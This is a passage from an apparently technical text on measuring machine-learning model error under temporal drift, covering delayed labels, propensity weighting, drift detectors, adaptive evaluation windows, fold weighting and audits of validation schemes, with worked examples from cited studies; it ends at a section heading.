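With $\alpha = 1$ all parts count equally, and with $\alpha = 2$ the first prediction counts twice as much as the last part. For nearest neighbours on Electricity, $\Psi_2$ is 63.0%, below the first prediction's 64.4%, so the revised predictions were worse on average. Grzenda and colleagues attribute this to daily and weekly cycles, since the most recent cases may come from a different time of day. If someone acts on the first prediction, for example by blocking a payment, the revisions don't matter and the operator should report only the first prediction's score.

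### Labels that depend on the decision

A lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants would default, and the lender's model rejects 250 applicants, including 150 of those 200. The other 750 get loans, and 50 of them default. The model's recall, the share of would-be defaulters it catches, is 150 out of 200, or 75%. Its error rate is 15%, counting the 50 defaults and the 100 good applicants it rejected. From the granted loans alone, the lender would measure a recall of zero, because the model missed every defaulter in that group, and an error rate of 6.7%.

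The lender can repair this by granting loans to a random 10% of the rejected applicants. On average, 15 of these 25 extra loans default. Simply adding them to the data gives a recall of 15 out of 65, or 23%, because the sample still contains too few rejected applicants. The standard correction, inverse-propensity weighting, divides each labelled case by the probability $\pi_i$ that it would get a label:

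$$\widehat{\text{recall}} = \frac{\sum_{i} c_i/\pi_i}{\sum_{i} 1/\pi_i}$$

Both sums run over the labelled defaults, and $c_i$ is 1 if the model rejected the applicant and 0 otherwise. The 15 defaults now count as 150, and the estimate is $150/200$, which is the true value. The estimate is noisy because each of those 15 defaults stands for ten, and a typical sample would give between 69% and 79%. If the lender never grants loans to rejected applicants, no weighting can recover the recall.

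Labels that are missing purely at random cause much less trouble. If a bank checks a random tenth of all payments, the score on those payments is unbiased but less precise.

### Quick outcomes arrive first

Even if every case eventually gets a label, the recent cases that already have one are mostly those whose labels arrive quickly. Suppose bad loans default after three months and good ones count as repaid after twelve. Among loans between three and twelve months old, all the known outcomes are defaults. The operator should leave out every loan younger than twelve months, including those that have already defaulted.

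Hêche, Ferdowsi and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Early Risk Stratification of Dosing Errors in Clinical Trials Using Machine Learning*, which used 42,112 trials from a US registry. Their models predict, before a trial starts, whether it will have an unusually high rate of dosing errors. They first planned to sort trials by start date, train on the earliest 70% and use the rest for validation and testing. But the data included only trials that had ended, so a trial that started late could appear only if it was short. The validation and test sets therefore contained too many short trials, which also tend to be small.

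Sorting by completion date instead made the distribution of trial sizes more similar across the three sets. Hêche and colleagues show this in plots but don't report how the choice changed the models' scores.

With this fix, the test no longer reproduces a prediction made at the start of a trial. Suppose the training set ends with trials completed in 2021. A trial that ran from 2018 to 2023 is then in the test set, but in 2018 nobody could have trained a model on results from 2021. Splitting by start date has a similar flaw, because a long trial in the training set may have ended during the test period.

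In a stricter test, the model would be trained only on results available by a chosen date and tested on trials that started afterwards. To avoid favouring short trials, the test period would have to be far enough in the past that nearly all of its trials had ended. If trials last many years, the test would then measure the performance of a model trained many years ago. Splitting by completion order can be a reasonable compromise if the relation between a trial's design and its errors changes slowly, but if it changes quickly, the score is probably somewhat optimistic.

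### Counting pending cases by their probabilities

An operator who wants a current score can't always wait for the labels. Prati and de Faria propose counting each unlabelled case provisionally, using probabilities calibrated to match the observed rates. If the model flags a payment with a fraud probability of 70%, the method adds 0.7 to the count of correct alerts and 0.3 to the count of false ones. When the label arrives, it subtracts the stored amounts and adds the true result. With a fading factor, the amounts subtracted and added both carry the reduced weight of an older case.

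The error in the provisional count of correct alerts is

$$\sum_{i} w_i\,(q_i - y_i)$$

where the sum runs over flagged cases without labels, $w_i$ is the case's weight, $q_i$ its probability of fraud, and $y_i$ is 1 for a fraud and 0 otherwise. Suppose 60 of 100 labelled alerts were frauds, and another 40 alerts with an average probability of 50% are waiting. The estimated precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is $(60 + 20)/140$, or 57%. If only 40% of the waiting alerts are frauds, the true figure is 54%. The error of about three points is the calibration error of ten points times the share of alerts still waiting.

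This method can be useless when it relies on the model's raw probabilities. Prati and de Faria tested it on 284,807 card payments, with a simulated rule that revealed all the labels of unflagged payments but only 10% of those of flagged ones. The true $F_1$ score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.012. The estimate from raw probabilities was 0.947, because it in effect counted the model's alerts as correct. When the researchers adjusted the probabilities using the labels that had arrived, the estimate was 0.011.

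In simulations with the same kind of 10% audit and no delay, recall on labelled cases alone was 43 points too low, and the interim estimate was one point too high. When the audit was combined with unequal delays, about 60 steps to confirm positive cases and five for negative ones, recall on labelled cases alone was 44 points too low and the interim estimate was nine points too high. With the same unequal delays but a label eventually arriving for every case, ignoring the waiting cases gave almost no bias, and the interim estimate was 5.5 points too high. Unequal delays probably raise the interim estimate because a case still waiting after several steps is more often positive than its original score suggests.

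The next table shows the bias relative to the score computed with all labels, on two real data sets. NSL-KDD contains records of network traffic, here divided into normal traffic and attacks. The audits and delays were simulated, and each figure is an average over 15 runs.

| Data, measure and average delay | Labelled cases only | Weighted by audit probability | Interim estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
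| Card fraud, recall, no delay | −0.426 | −0.005 | −0.010 |
| Card fraud, recall, 300 cases | −0.416 | −0.004 | −0.140 |
| NSL-KDD, recall, no delay | −0.235 | 0.000 | −0.004 |
| NSL-KDD, specificity, no delay | +0.036 | 0.000 | −0.074 |
| NSL-KDD, precision, no delay | −0.001 | −0.001 | −0.089 |
| NSL-KDD, $F_1$, no delay | −0.133 | 0.000 | −0.049 |

For precision and specificity (the share of negative cases that the model leaves unflagged), the correction did worse on NSL-KDD than ignoring the missing labels. In one run that Prati and de Faria examined, the adjusted probabilities averaged 86% on unlabelled alerts, but 96% of those alerts were real attacks.

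Weighting by the audit probability was the most accurate method in every row. Prati and de Faria note that they knew the exact probability only because they had simulated the audit, but a bank that audits payments at random would know it too. Weighting works best for averages over a long record. With a fading factor of 0.999 on the fraud data, the memory held fewer than two frauds on average, and the weighted recall was 29 points too low, with a standard deviation of 41 points.

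Interim estimates also can't reveal real drift before the labels arrive. If fraudsters adopt a scheme that the model scores as harmless, the estimate counts those payments as harmless while they await labels, so estimated recall stays high until customers complain. If the label delay is longer than the evaluation window, the estimates can't reveal the drift even later, because every case leaves the window before its label arrives and the score contains only the model's own probabilities.

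### Class shares and real drift

Once labels arrive, a fall in the score may mean only that one class has become rarer. If a share $\pi$ of cases is positive, and the model has recall $r$ and specificity $s$, its precision is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)(1-s)}$$

With $r = s = 0.85$, a fall in the positive share from 50% to 5% cuts precision from 85% to 23%. Recall and specificity stay the same as long as the distribution of cases within each class does. Prati and de Faria therefore monitor these two measures to separate a change in class shares from what they call concept drift. The two measures detect only changes in how the model performs within a class, though, and by the definition used earlier, a change in class shares can itself be real drift.

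Their simulations show the difference. In the second row, the rule that determines the label changed abruptly, which also made positive cases rarer.

| Change | $F_1$ | Accuracy | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive share falls from 50% to 5% | −0.49 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Labelling rule changes | −0.60 | −0.24 | 0.00 | −0.26 |

If recall and the share of positives both fall, an ordinary fading average gives too much weight to the earlier period, when positives were common. Prati and de Faria avoid this by updating recall only when a positive label arrives and specificity only when a negative one does.

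Their detector compares both averages with reference values from a warm-up period, and they set its threshold so that 5% of runs without a change would raise an alarm. On synthetic streams, a change in class shares did not increase its false alarm rate. The same change raised the false alarm rate of DDM, which monitors the overall error rate, by up to 70 percentage points when the model was better on one class than the other. The new detector detected a sudden 20-point fall in specificity in 86% of runs and a 20-point fall in recall in 53%. Detection of the fall in recall depended on how many positives arrived after the change, rising from 19% of runs with about 25 positives to 85% with about 250.

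Prati and de Faria repeated the test on Electricity, Airlines, NSL-KDD and Covertype, using boosted trees that they trained once and then froze. They drew cases at random within each class to change the class shares without changing anything else. The detector again raised no extra false alarms. When they damaged the models' most important inputs, the detector raised an alarm in 90% to 99% of runs.

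The results were much worse when the cases of each class stayed in their original order. With the same thresholds and no added change, the detector raised an alarm in 99% of runs on Electricity and 73% to 78% on Airlines. Some of these alarms may be correct, because both streams drift, and streaks of errors explain part of the rest. Setting the thresholds on the original order removed the false alarms, but the detector then had almost no ability to detect the damage.

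With more than two classes, specificity is no longer safe to monitor. If a model often labels attack type C as type A but never labels B as A, the specificity for A falls when C replaces some of B, even though the model hasn't changed. The operator should instead track, for each true class, how often the model predicts each label. In simulations where all of a class's errors went to one other class, a shift in class shares raised the false alarm rate by up to 74 percentage points for detectors based on recall and specificity. Tracking the predicted labels within each true class kept the increase below three points.

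## Deciding how much weight to give older test results

An operator estimating a model's current error rate must decide how many past periods of test results to use. Older results increase the sample size, but the error rate may have changed since they were collected. Suppose a model got 12% of last month's 500 cases wrong. The 95% interval for its error rate extends about 2.8 percentage points either side. A full year of results gives 6,000 cases and narrows the interval to 0.8 points, but if the error rate was 8% last spring, the result estimates the yearly average rather than the current rate.

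### How far off an average of recent periods can be

Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, put a bound on this error for a fixed model. Let $\mu_j$ be the model's expected loss in period $j$, and $t$ the current period. The operator averages all $n_k$ losses from the last $k$ periods to get $\hat\mu_k$. The expected value of that average, $\bar\mu_k$, is a mixture of the $\mu_j$, so the error splits into two parts:

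$$|\hat\mu_k - \mu_t| \;\le\; |\bar\mu_k - \mu_t| + |\hat\mu_k - \bar\mu_k|$$

The first part is bias from drift. It can't exceed the largest difference between the current expected loss and that of any period in the window. The second part is sampling noise. If the cases are independent and the losses span a range of at most $M$, Bernstein's inequality limits it, so with probability at least $1-\delta$

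$$|\hat\mu_k - \mu_t| \;\le\; \max_{t-k<j\le t}|\mu_j - \mu_t| \;+\; \sigma_k\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n_k}} + \frac{2M\ln(2/\delta)}{3n_k}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the average variance of the losses within a period. A longer window can only increase the first term, and it usually reduces the other two.

Suppose the expected loss changes by at most $D$ per period and each period has one case. Without constants and logarithms, the bound is then $(k-1)D + 1/\sqrt{k}$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

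$$k^* = \left(\frac{1}{2D}\right)^{2/3}, \qquad \text{error} \approx 1.9\,D^{1/3}$$

The best window therefore has a length of order $D^{-2/3}$ and gives an error of order $D^{1/3}$, the lowest order possible according to earlier theory. If the drift is a thousand times slower, the best window is a hundred times longer, but the error is only ten times smaller.

Suppose an error rate near 10% rises steadily by one percentage point every 1,000 cases. An average over the latest $k$ cases lags the current rate by $kD/2$, where $D$ is the rise per case, and has a standard deviation of $0.3/\sqrt{k}$. Its root-mean-square error is smallest, at 1.05 points, when the window holds about 1,200 cases. Halving the window raises the error to about 1.25 points, and doubling it raises the error to about 1.36, so a rough guess at the speed of drift is good enough. However, a window four times too long more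 than doubles the error.

The bound applies only to losses on cases that the model did not train on. A model frozen in January has such losses from February onwards, but a model retrained yesterday has none unless the operator held back some cases from every period. The bound also covers only the current period. If the model will be in use for another $s$ periods, its expected loss can change by up to a further $sD$, whichever window is used.

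### Letting the data choose the window

In practice nobody knows $D$. Han and colleagues replace both unknown terms with estimates from the data:

1. For every window length $k$, compute the average loss $\hat\mu_k$ and the sample variance $\hat v_k^2$.
2. Estimate the noise as
$$\hat\psi_k = \hat v_k\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta')}{n_k}} + \frac{8M\ln(2/\delta')}{3(n_k-1)}$$
3. Estimate the bias by comparing the window with every shorter one, counting negative values as zero:
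$$\hat\phi_k = \max_{i\le k}\big(|\hat\mu_k-\hat\mu_i| - \hat\psi_k - \hat\psi_i\big)_+$$
4. Choose the window with the smallest $\hat\phi_k+\hat\psi_k$ and report its average.

In step 3, two windows may differ by chance, so the method subtracts the noise of both and treats only the remainder as drift.

The example has five periods with 2,500 cases each. From newest to oldest, the model's error rates were 20%, 22%, 21%, 10% and 10%. The table uses $\delta'=0.1$ and $M=0$, as in Han and colleagues' experiments. The last three columns are in percentage points.

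| Periods in window | Average error rate | Noise | Bias | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 1.96 | 0 | 1.96 |
| 2 | 21.0% | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 21.0% | 1.15 | 0 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 18.25% | 0.95 | 0.65 | 1.60 |
| 5 | 16.6% | 0.81 | 2.43 | 3.25 |

The average error rate over four periods is 2.75 points lower than the average over three. Noise could explain 0.95 + 1.15 = 2.10 points of the difference, which leaves an estimated bias of 0.65 points. The method therefore uses three periods and gives an error rate of 21%. This seems right because the error rate doubled just after the oldest of the four periods.

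The method needs a lot of data to detect such a change. With the same error rates but only 400 cases per period, noise could explain every difference, so the method would use all five periods and report 16.6%. The experiments used a more responsive version of the method than the theorem behind it covers. The theorem requires $M=1$ for 0–1 loss and a much smaller $\delta'$, about 0.007 here for 90% confidence. With those values and 2,500 cases per period, the method would use four periods and report 18.25%.

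When the noise estimates hold, the error of the chosen average is at most three times the smallest sum of true bias and estimated noise across all windows. This guarantee concerns the accuracy of the estimate, whereas the guarantee for ADWIN, the adaptive window described earlier, concerns false alarms and missed changes. After an abrupt change, the method's error is within a logarithmic factor of the error an operator would get by knowing the date of the change and dropping all earlier results.

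Wavelets, which split a series into fluctuations of different lengths, are an alternative to a window. *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift*, by Baby, Tang and colleagues, uses them to estimate the current value by shrinking small fluctuations towards zero, and proves that this also achieves an optimal error bound without advance knowledge of the drift.

### Choosing between models

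Old results are often more useful for comparing two models than for estimating either model's error rate. Suppose the cases get harder, and one model's error rate rises from 10% to 20% while the other's rises from 12% to 22%. The old results now understate each model's error rate by ten points, but they still give the correct difference of two points between the models.

Han and colleagues therefore apply the adaptive window to the difference between the two models' losses on each case, and choose the model that is better on average over the selected window. Drift then matters only if it changes this difference. The difference is also usually less noisy, because the models tend to make mistakes on the same cases. For squared error, they prove a faster rate when labels and predictions are bounded and the inputs don't drift. If the last $K$ periods were stable and contain $n$ cases, and one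 of the models is already close to the best possible, the loss from choosing the wrong model shrinks roughly as $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$. They note that estimating each model's error separately and picking the model with the lower estimate can't achieve this rate.

With more than two candidates, they run a knockout tournament. Ten models need nine comparisons, each with its own window.

They compared the tournament with fixed windows of 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 periods in four tests. The first two were simulations of 100 periods, where the candidates estimated a mean by averaging over training windows of different lengths. The mean stayed constant in one simulation and went through large jumps, a wave, a stable stretch and random steps in the other. Each period had only two to four validation cases. The third test estimated the weekly share of machine-learning preprints about deep learning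 over 200 weeks, with five validation papers a week. The fourth predicted the logarithm of apartment prices in Dubai from 211,432 sales over 192 months, choosing among ten models (random forests and boosted trees, each with five training windows).

The table, from Han and colleagues, shows the squared error of the chosen model. The first three rows leave out the error that would remain even with a perfect estimate, and the preprint figures are in thousandths.

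| Data | Adaptive | 1 period | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant mean | 0.015 | 0.043 | 0.025 | 0.013 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Changing mean | 0.139 | 0.157 | 0.171 | 0.539 | 1.034 | 1.067 |
| Preprint topics | 2.4 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Dubai apartments | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0.069 | 0.071 | 0.091 | 0.095 |

The adaptive window was best only for the changing mean. On the preprints, its error was about 40% higher than the best fixed window's. A fixed window of 16 periods did at least as well as the adaptive window on three of the four data sets, but its error was nearly four times as large on the other. The adaptive window seems most useful as protection against large errors when an operator doesn't know how fast the data drift. An operator who knows that the data drift slowly can probably do slightly better with a long fixed window.

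Han and colleagues divided each period's cases at random into training, validation and test sets. The newest training and validation data therefore came from the same period as the test data, so none of these tests involved forecasting. If labels arrived after a long delay, even the best window would describe conditions that had already passed.

### Weighting forward-chaining folds

Forward chaining fits a separate model for each fold, so the scores don't all belong to one model. The operator usually wants to know which configuration (the type of model and its settings) to refit and deploy. Baranovski keeps all the folds and asks how much weight to give each one. Fold $k$ gets a weight $w_k$, the weights add up to 1, and the operator chooses the configuration with the lowest weighted average error.

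Baranovski's bound limits how much worse the chosen configuration can be in deployment than the best one. It assumes that the distance between the distributions of two periods is at most $L$ times the gap between them raised to a power $\alpha$, where distance means total variation as before. With losses between 0 and $M$, the bound has the form

$$M\sum_k w_k(q+u_k) + M\sum_k w_k(b_k+r_k) + \text{fitting error} + M\|w\|_2\sqrt{\frac{m}{2N}}\left(\sqrt{\ln\tfrac{3J}{\delta}}+\sqrt{\ln\tfrac{3}{\delta}}\right)$$

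Each fold tests on $m$ periods with at least $N$ cases in total, and $J$ is the number of configurations. The four drift terms are limits on these distances:

- $q$: from the final training window to deployment
- $u_k$: from the fold's test periods to the final training window
- $b_k$: from the fold's training window to its own test periods
- $r_k$: from the fold's training window to deployment

The folds can make the chosen configuration look too good or the best one look too bad, and each sum covers one of these errors. Only $u_k$ and $r_k$ grow with the age of the fold, so moving weight to recent folds reduces both sums.

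The noise term depends on $\|w\|_2$, the square root of the sum of squared weights. This norm is lowest, at $1/\sqrt{K}$, when all $K$ folds have equal weight, and rises to 1 when one fold has all the weight. More cases per period reduce the noise term but not the drift terms, so the weights that minimise the bound concentrate on recent folds when each period has many cases and spread over more folds when each has few.

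Equal weights can make the error bound uninformative on a long record. A loss can't exceed $M$, so Baranovski caps each fold's contribution to either sum at $M$. If $L=0.02$ and $\alpha=1$, a fold reaches the cap once its test block ends 50 periods before the final training window. On a record of 1,000 periods, about 95% of the folds would be at the cap, and the bound would be no better than the trivial one, that the excess error is at most $M$. Equal weights might still choose well, but the theory no longer rules out a bad choice.

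In the simulation described earlier, where the most useful of four features gradually changed, weighting all folds equally did lead to choosing the worst feature on a long record. Each period had ten cases, and every fold trained on five periods and tested on the next. Baranovski used weights that shrink by a factor $\rho$ with each step back in time, so $\rho=1$ gives equal weights and $\rho=0$ uses only the last fold. With $\rho=0.8$, the excess error stayed low however long the record grew. With the last fold alone, the excess error also didn't depend on the record's length, but it was about three times as high, because a feature that had long stopped being useful sometimes scored best on the ten test cases. On a record of only ten periods, equal weights gave a lower excess error than the last fold alone (0.023 against 0.066).

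### Earnings and flight delays

Baranovski then tried three weightings on two real records: equal weights, the last fold alone, and weights that halve every five periods. The halving rule spreads the weight about as widely as 14 equally weighted folds would. Each configuration was a regression on a single characteristic, and each fold again used five periods for training and one for testing. Baranovski treated all the data from a period as the population and drew smaller samples from it, so the true error of every choice was known.

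The first record covers hourly wages of full-time US workers from 1975 to 2025. The best single predictor of pay was sex until 1982 and education from 1983 on. With samples of 2,000 workers a year, all three weightings selected the wrong predictor for 1983, because no fold had yet tested on a year in which education was best. Selection based on the last fold alone then switched to education quickly, while the halving weights took until 1988 and the equal weights until 1990.

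The next table shows the average excess error for deployment years from 1986 to 2025, in thousandths.

| Workers per year | Last fold only | Halving every five years | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11.8 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| 2,000 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

A single test year was too noisy to rank the predictors with 50 workers, but it was enough with 2,000. Because the change lasted, the newest year was also the most relevant. Both predictors had a squared error of about 0.28, though, so with 2,000 workers a year, even weighting all years equally raised the error by only about 0.3%.

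The second record covers delays on US domestic flights from 2010 to 2025, by month. Departure hour was the best predictor in 137 of 186 months. In the others, a different characteristic, such as the airline, was slightly better, usually for only a month or two. Choosing the predictor by the last fold repeatedly led to picking one of these characteristics after its brief lead had ended. With 2,000 flights a month, weighting the folds equally led to picking departure hour every time.

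With 250 or more flights a month, equal weights did best of the three and using only the last fold did worst. The last fold's average disadvantage was 5.6 squared minutes with 250 flights, 1.1 with 2,000 and 0.56 with 10,000. It was still 0.35 when every fold used all the flights, so noise was not the only cause. The newest month was also often a misleading guide to the next. With 100 flights or fewer, all three did far worse because the folds had too little training data to fit the more detailed predictors.

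Baranovski found that seasonal weights, which counted only folds from the same calendar month, gave almost no improvement without noise and made things worse with it. When a characteristic other than departure hour was best in a given month, it was best again in the same month a year later only 12% of the time.

The halving rule was never the worst of the three in either record, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a compromise between two extremes will often rank in the middle. At 250 flights a month, its excess error was 2.4 times that of the best fixed decay rate. Baranovski chose the flight data to test short-lived changes, so the two records illustrate two kinds of drift but don't show how common each is.

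The operator can't use the theory to set the weights either. Minimising the bound is an easy convex problem, but it requires $L$ and $\alpha$, which the operator doesn't know. On both records, the noise terms alone were about 200 times the excess error that Baranovski observed. A sensible default is to halve the weights over one training window, then check how different rates of decay would have done at earlier deployment dates. Tuning the rate on the same scores used to choose the model would break the guarantee, which requires weights fixed in advance.

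Weights that work well for choosing a configuration can still give a poor estimate of its error. If every configuration's error has risen by five points since the older folds, the ranking from those folds is still correct, but including them in the average makes the error estimate too low.

### Why the newest block is not always the best validation set

Many practitioners train on older data and validate on the newest block. This puts all the weight on one fold, so the result can be noisy and may also reflect a change that won't last.

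Reserving the most recent data for validation also keeps it out of training unless the operator refits the model afterwards. In the drifting-mean example, reserving the last ten periods for validation and deploying a model trained on the ten before them raises the deployed error from 1.04 to 1.16. Refitting avoids this, but neural networks often need validation data during training to decide when to stop.

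*Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, by Cai and Ye, measured these effects on the eight data sets of *TabReD*, which include loan defaults, delivery times and house prices. *TabReD*'s own procedure validates on the newest block before the test period. Cai and Ye changed only how the rows before the test period were divided, and isolated three effects with three types of neural network. The gains are average percentage improvements in AUC or in scores based on squared error.

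| Change to the split | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Training rows closer to the test period, same validation rows | +1.62% |
| Time from training to validation closer to time from training to test | +0.59% |
| Validation rows before the training rows instead of after | −0.91% |

Fresh training data mattered most. Validating on rows from before the training period hurt performance, but less than fresher training data helped it. Cai and Ye therefore proposed validating on the oldest rows and training on everything after them up to the test period. This assumes that drift is similar in both directions, so that a model's error a month before its training data resembles its error a month after. The assumption failed most clearly on a house-price data set and a shopping-offer data set, both of which had very uneven numbers of rows over time.

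Across 11 methods, the proposed split improved on the newest-block baseline by 2.18% on average, and random validation rows improved on it by 2.17%. The gains varied widely between data sets. For CatBoost, a boosted-tree method, the proposed split improved results by about 10% on the shopping offers and 7% on the house prices, but by only about 0.3% on average across the other six. The evidence against using the newest block for validation therefore comes mainly from two data sets.

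The 154% rise in standard deviation mentioned earlier for random validation rows is an average raised by two boosted-tree methods with very stable baseline scores, which had increases of 456% and 616%. Without them, the average is about 69%. Cai and Ye also used three random splits but only one version of each time-based split, so the results for random rows include variation between splits that the time-based results don't. An operator who draws only one random split does face that variation, but could reduce it by averaging models from several splits.

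There is no agreed procedure yet. *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data* (2025) notes that temporal tables lack a standard training protocol and reports results with both randomly chosen validation rows and Cai and Ye's split. Its method, which adjusts how a model uses its inputs over time, was generally competitive under both.

These experiments compare splits without a final refit on all the earlier rows, so they matter less to an operator who does refit, as in the forward-chaining steps above. When refitting a neural network, the operator can reuse the number of training passes that worked in earlier folds, or hold out a small random sample to decide when to stop. The score on that sample is not a forecast of deployed error.

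## Testing whether an evaluation scheme tracks deployed error

An operator can test an evaluation scheme by picking a past date, computing the error estimate the scheme would have given then, and comparing it with the error the deployed model would have made afterwards. Repeating this at several dates shows whether the scheme tracks deployed error or consistently overestimates or underestimates it.

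### The audit procedure

1. Choose several past dates, far enough apart that the periods following them don't overlap.
2. At each date, hide everything that was not yet available, including late labels and values that the database later corrected.
3. Compute each scheme's estimate for each candidate model from the remaining data.
4. Train each candidate exactly as for live use, with the same training window and tuning routine.
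5. Run it through the hidden period on the planned retraining schedule and average its losses.
6. Compare the estimates with these averages.

Forward chaining can be one of the schemes under test. Each audit date then has its own full set of folds, all of which come before the hidden period.

Let $\hat E_{m,t}$ be a scheme's estimate for model $m$ at date $t$, and $D_{m,t}$ the error in the hidden period. Three of the four useful measures are

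$$\text{bias} = \operatorname{mean}_{m,t}\big(\hat E_{m,t}-D_{m,t}\big), \qquad \text{absolute error} = \operatorname{mean}_{m,t}\big|\hat E_{m,t}-D_{m,t}\big|$$

$$\text{regret} = \operatorname{mean}_{t}\Big(D_{\hat m_t,t}-\min_m D_{m,t}\Big)$$

where $\hat m_t$ is the model with the lowest estimate at date $t$. Regret is the extra error from choosing the model that the scheme preferred. The fourth measure is rank agreement, the rank correlation between estimates and deployed errors across models, computed at each date and then averaged.

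These measures can rank schemes differently. Suppose three models have deployed errors of 10%, 11% and 12%. A scheme that estimates 5%, 6% and 7% underestimates each error by five points but ranks the models correctly, so its regret is zero. A scheme that estimates 11%, 10% and 12% has no bias and a mean absolute error of 0.7 points, but an operator who relies on it would choose the second model, for a regret of one point.

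### Auditing the drifting-mean example

The table shows the results of auditing the all-history model from the drifting-mean example, where the average label rises by 0.02 per period. The audits at periods 60, 80 and 100 each hide the next ten periods. The last-block scheme trains on all the visible periods except the latest ten and tests on those ten.

| Audit date | Deployed error | Shuffled estimate | Bias | Last-block estimate | Bias |
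|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.49 | 1.12 | −0.37 | 1.36 | −0.13 |
| 80 | 1.81 | 1.21 | −0.60 | 1.64 | −0.17 |
| 100 | 2.21 | 1.33 | −0.88 | 2.00 | −0.21 |

Both schemes underestimate deployed error at every date, and the underestimate grows over time. The deployed model's training mean falls further behind the current level as the record gets longer. The model in the last-block test has ten fewer periods of history, so it lags by 0.1 less. Because error depends on the square of the lag, this 0.1 difference produces a larger gap in error at each later date.

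The average over all growing-window folds does little better than shuffling, with biases of −0.31, −0.52 and −0.78.

Because the bias grows, an operator can't correct a new estimate by adding the average of the old biases. A proportional correction works better for the last-block estimate, which was about 9% too low at both earlier dates. Dividing the estimate of 2.00 at period 100 by 0.91 gives 2.20, almost exactly the deployed error. The shuffled estimate was 25% too low at period 60 and 33% too low at period 80, and correcting by the average of the two gives only 1.88 for period 100.

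A growing bias can also be a sign that the model needs changing. Suppose the operator adds a second candidate, trained on only the last ten periods. Its deployed error and its last-block estimate are both 1.04 at every date. The last-block scheme chooses the right model each time, so it has zero regret, even though its estimate for the other candidate is biased. Shuffling the full record gives both candidates the same score. A team that broke the tie by choosing the model trained on more data would have regret of 0.45, 0.77 and 1.17 at the three dates.

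### Eleven schemes on 62 real series

In a 2019 study, Cerqueira and colleagues ran an audit of this kind, with one audit date per series. They computed each scheme's error estimate on the first 70% of a series, then retrained the model on that full 70% and measured its error on the remaining 30%. The model was Cubist, a rule-based regression method, which they used to predict the next value from recent ones. They report that the lasso and random forests led to similar conclusions.

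Four of the 11 schemes were forms of cross-validation: shuffled, blocked, modified and hv-blocked. The other seven, which kept time order, were a single holdout, a holdout repeated at ten random origins, forward chaining with a growing window, a sliding window or a gap, and prequential evaluation after every observation with a growing or sliding window. The data were 62 real series, most with a few thousand half-hourly, hourly or daily observations, and 1,000 simulated series from each of three stationary processes, each series 200 values long.

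Cerqueira and colleagues ranked the schemes by absolute error on each series and averaged the ranks.

| Series | Best average rank | Worst or among the worst |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated autoregression | Forward chaining with a gap | Single holdout |
| Simulated moving average | hv-blocked cross-validation | Forward chaining and prequential |
| Simulated seasonal series | No clear order | No clear order |
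| 31 real series, stationary | Shuffled cross-validation, then repeated holdout | Not singled out |
| 31 real series, non-stationary | Single and repeated holdout | Shuffled cross-validation |

A statistical test classified each real series as stationary or non-stationary. Across all 62 series, repeated and single holdout performed best, and blocked cross-validation was the best of the four cross-validation schemes. The cross-validation schemes tended to underestimate error, while the time-ordered schemes tended to overestimate it.

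The split between stationary and non-stationary series fits the theory well, but the design probably favors the holdout. The deployed model was frozen for the last 30% of the series, and the single holdout similarly trains on 70% of the available data and tests on 30%. Prequential evaluation after every observation estimates the error of a model that keeps learning. The study deployed no models of that kind, so it provides little evidence about how well prequential estimates work for them.

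Shuffled validation's first-place ranking on stationary series is also uncertain. Cerqueira and colleagues expanded the study to 174 real series for the 2020 journal version, which recommends blocked cross-validation for stationary series and still recommends repeated holdout for non-stationary ones. An operator also has to decide whether a series is stationary before seeing the hidden period, and a series that has been stationary so far may not stay that way.

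### Tweets in thirteen languages

In *How to evaluate sentiment classifiers for Twitter time-ordered data?*, Mozetič, Torgo and colleagues (2018) audited many dates within each record. They had about 1.4 million tweets in 13 languages, which native speakers had labelled as negative, neutral or positive. For each language, they took the first 10,000 tweets, then the first 20,000, and so on, each time hiding the next 10,000. This gave 138 audits, all of support vector machines.

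The table shows the median difference between a scheme's estimate and the score on the hidden tweets. Alpha measures agreement with the human labels, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The other score averages $F_1$ over the positive and negative classes. Higher scores are better, so a positive difference means the estimate was optimistic, whereas for errors a negative difference does.

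| Scheme | Alpha | $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled cross-validation | +0.046 | +0.030 |
| Blocked cross-validation | +0.013 | +0.016 |
| Blocked, with balanced classes | +0.009 | +0.008 |
| Time-ordered, 9:1 training to test, 20 samples | −0.020 | −0.013 |
| Time-ordered, 9:1, 10 samples | −0.023 | −0.009 |
| Time-ordered, 2:1, 10 samples | −0.031 | −0.013 |

Shuffled validation had significantly larger absolute errors than blocked validation on both measures. The best blocked scheme and the best time-ordered scheme did not differ significantly. Mozetič and colleagues compared averages for each of the 13 languages, which is sensible because the audits within a language share most of their training data.

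The medians hide large differences between languages. On the Albanian tweets, which were poorly labelled, shuffled validation overestimated Alpha by a median of 0.206, although the classifier never scored above 0.210 on hidden tweets. On the English tweets, all six schemes slightly underestimated Alpha. The hidden tweets always came immediately after the training tweets, so the audit doesn't show how accurate the schemes would have been for a model left in service for longer. Replies and retweets across the boundary between the two sets may also have inflated the scores on the hidden tweets.

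The time-ordered schemes were pessimistic here and on the 62 series, but they are optimistic in the drifting-mean example. Each fold trains on less data than the final model, which makes the error estimate too pessimistic, but the final model also faces conditions that have drifted further, which makes the estimate too optimistic. The smaller training sets probably had the larger effect on the tweets, since the scheme with the smallest training share was the most pessimistic on Alpha. Drift had the larger effect in the simulation by Hornung and colleagues, where strong drift continued past the end of the record. An audit shows which effect has been larger on the operator's own data.

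### Good estimates and good choices

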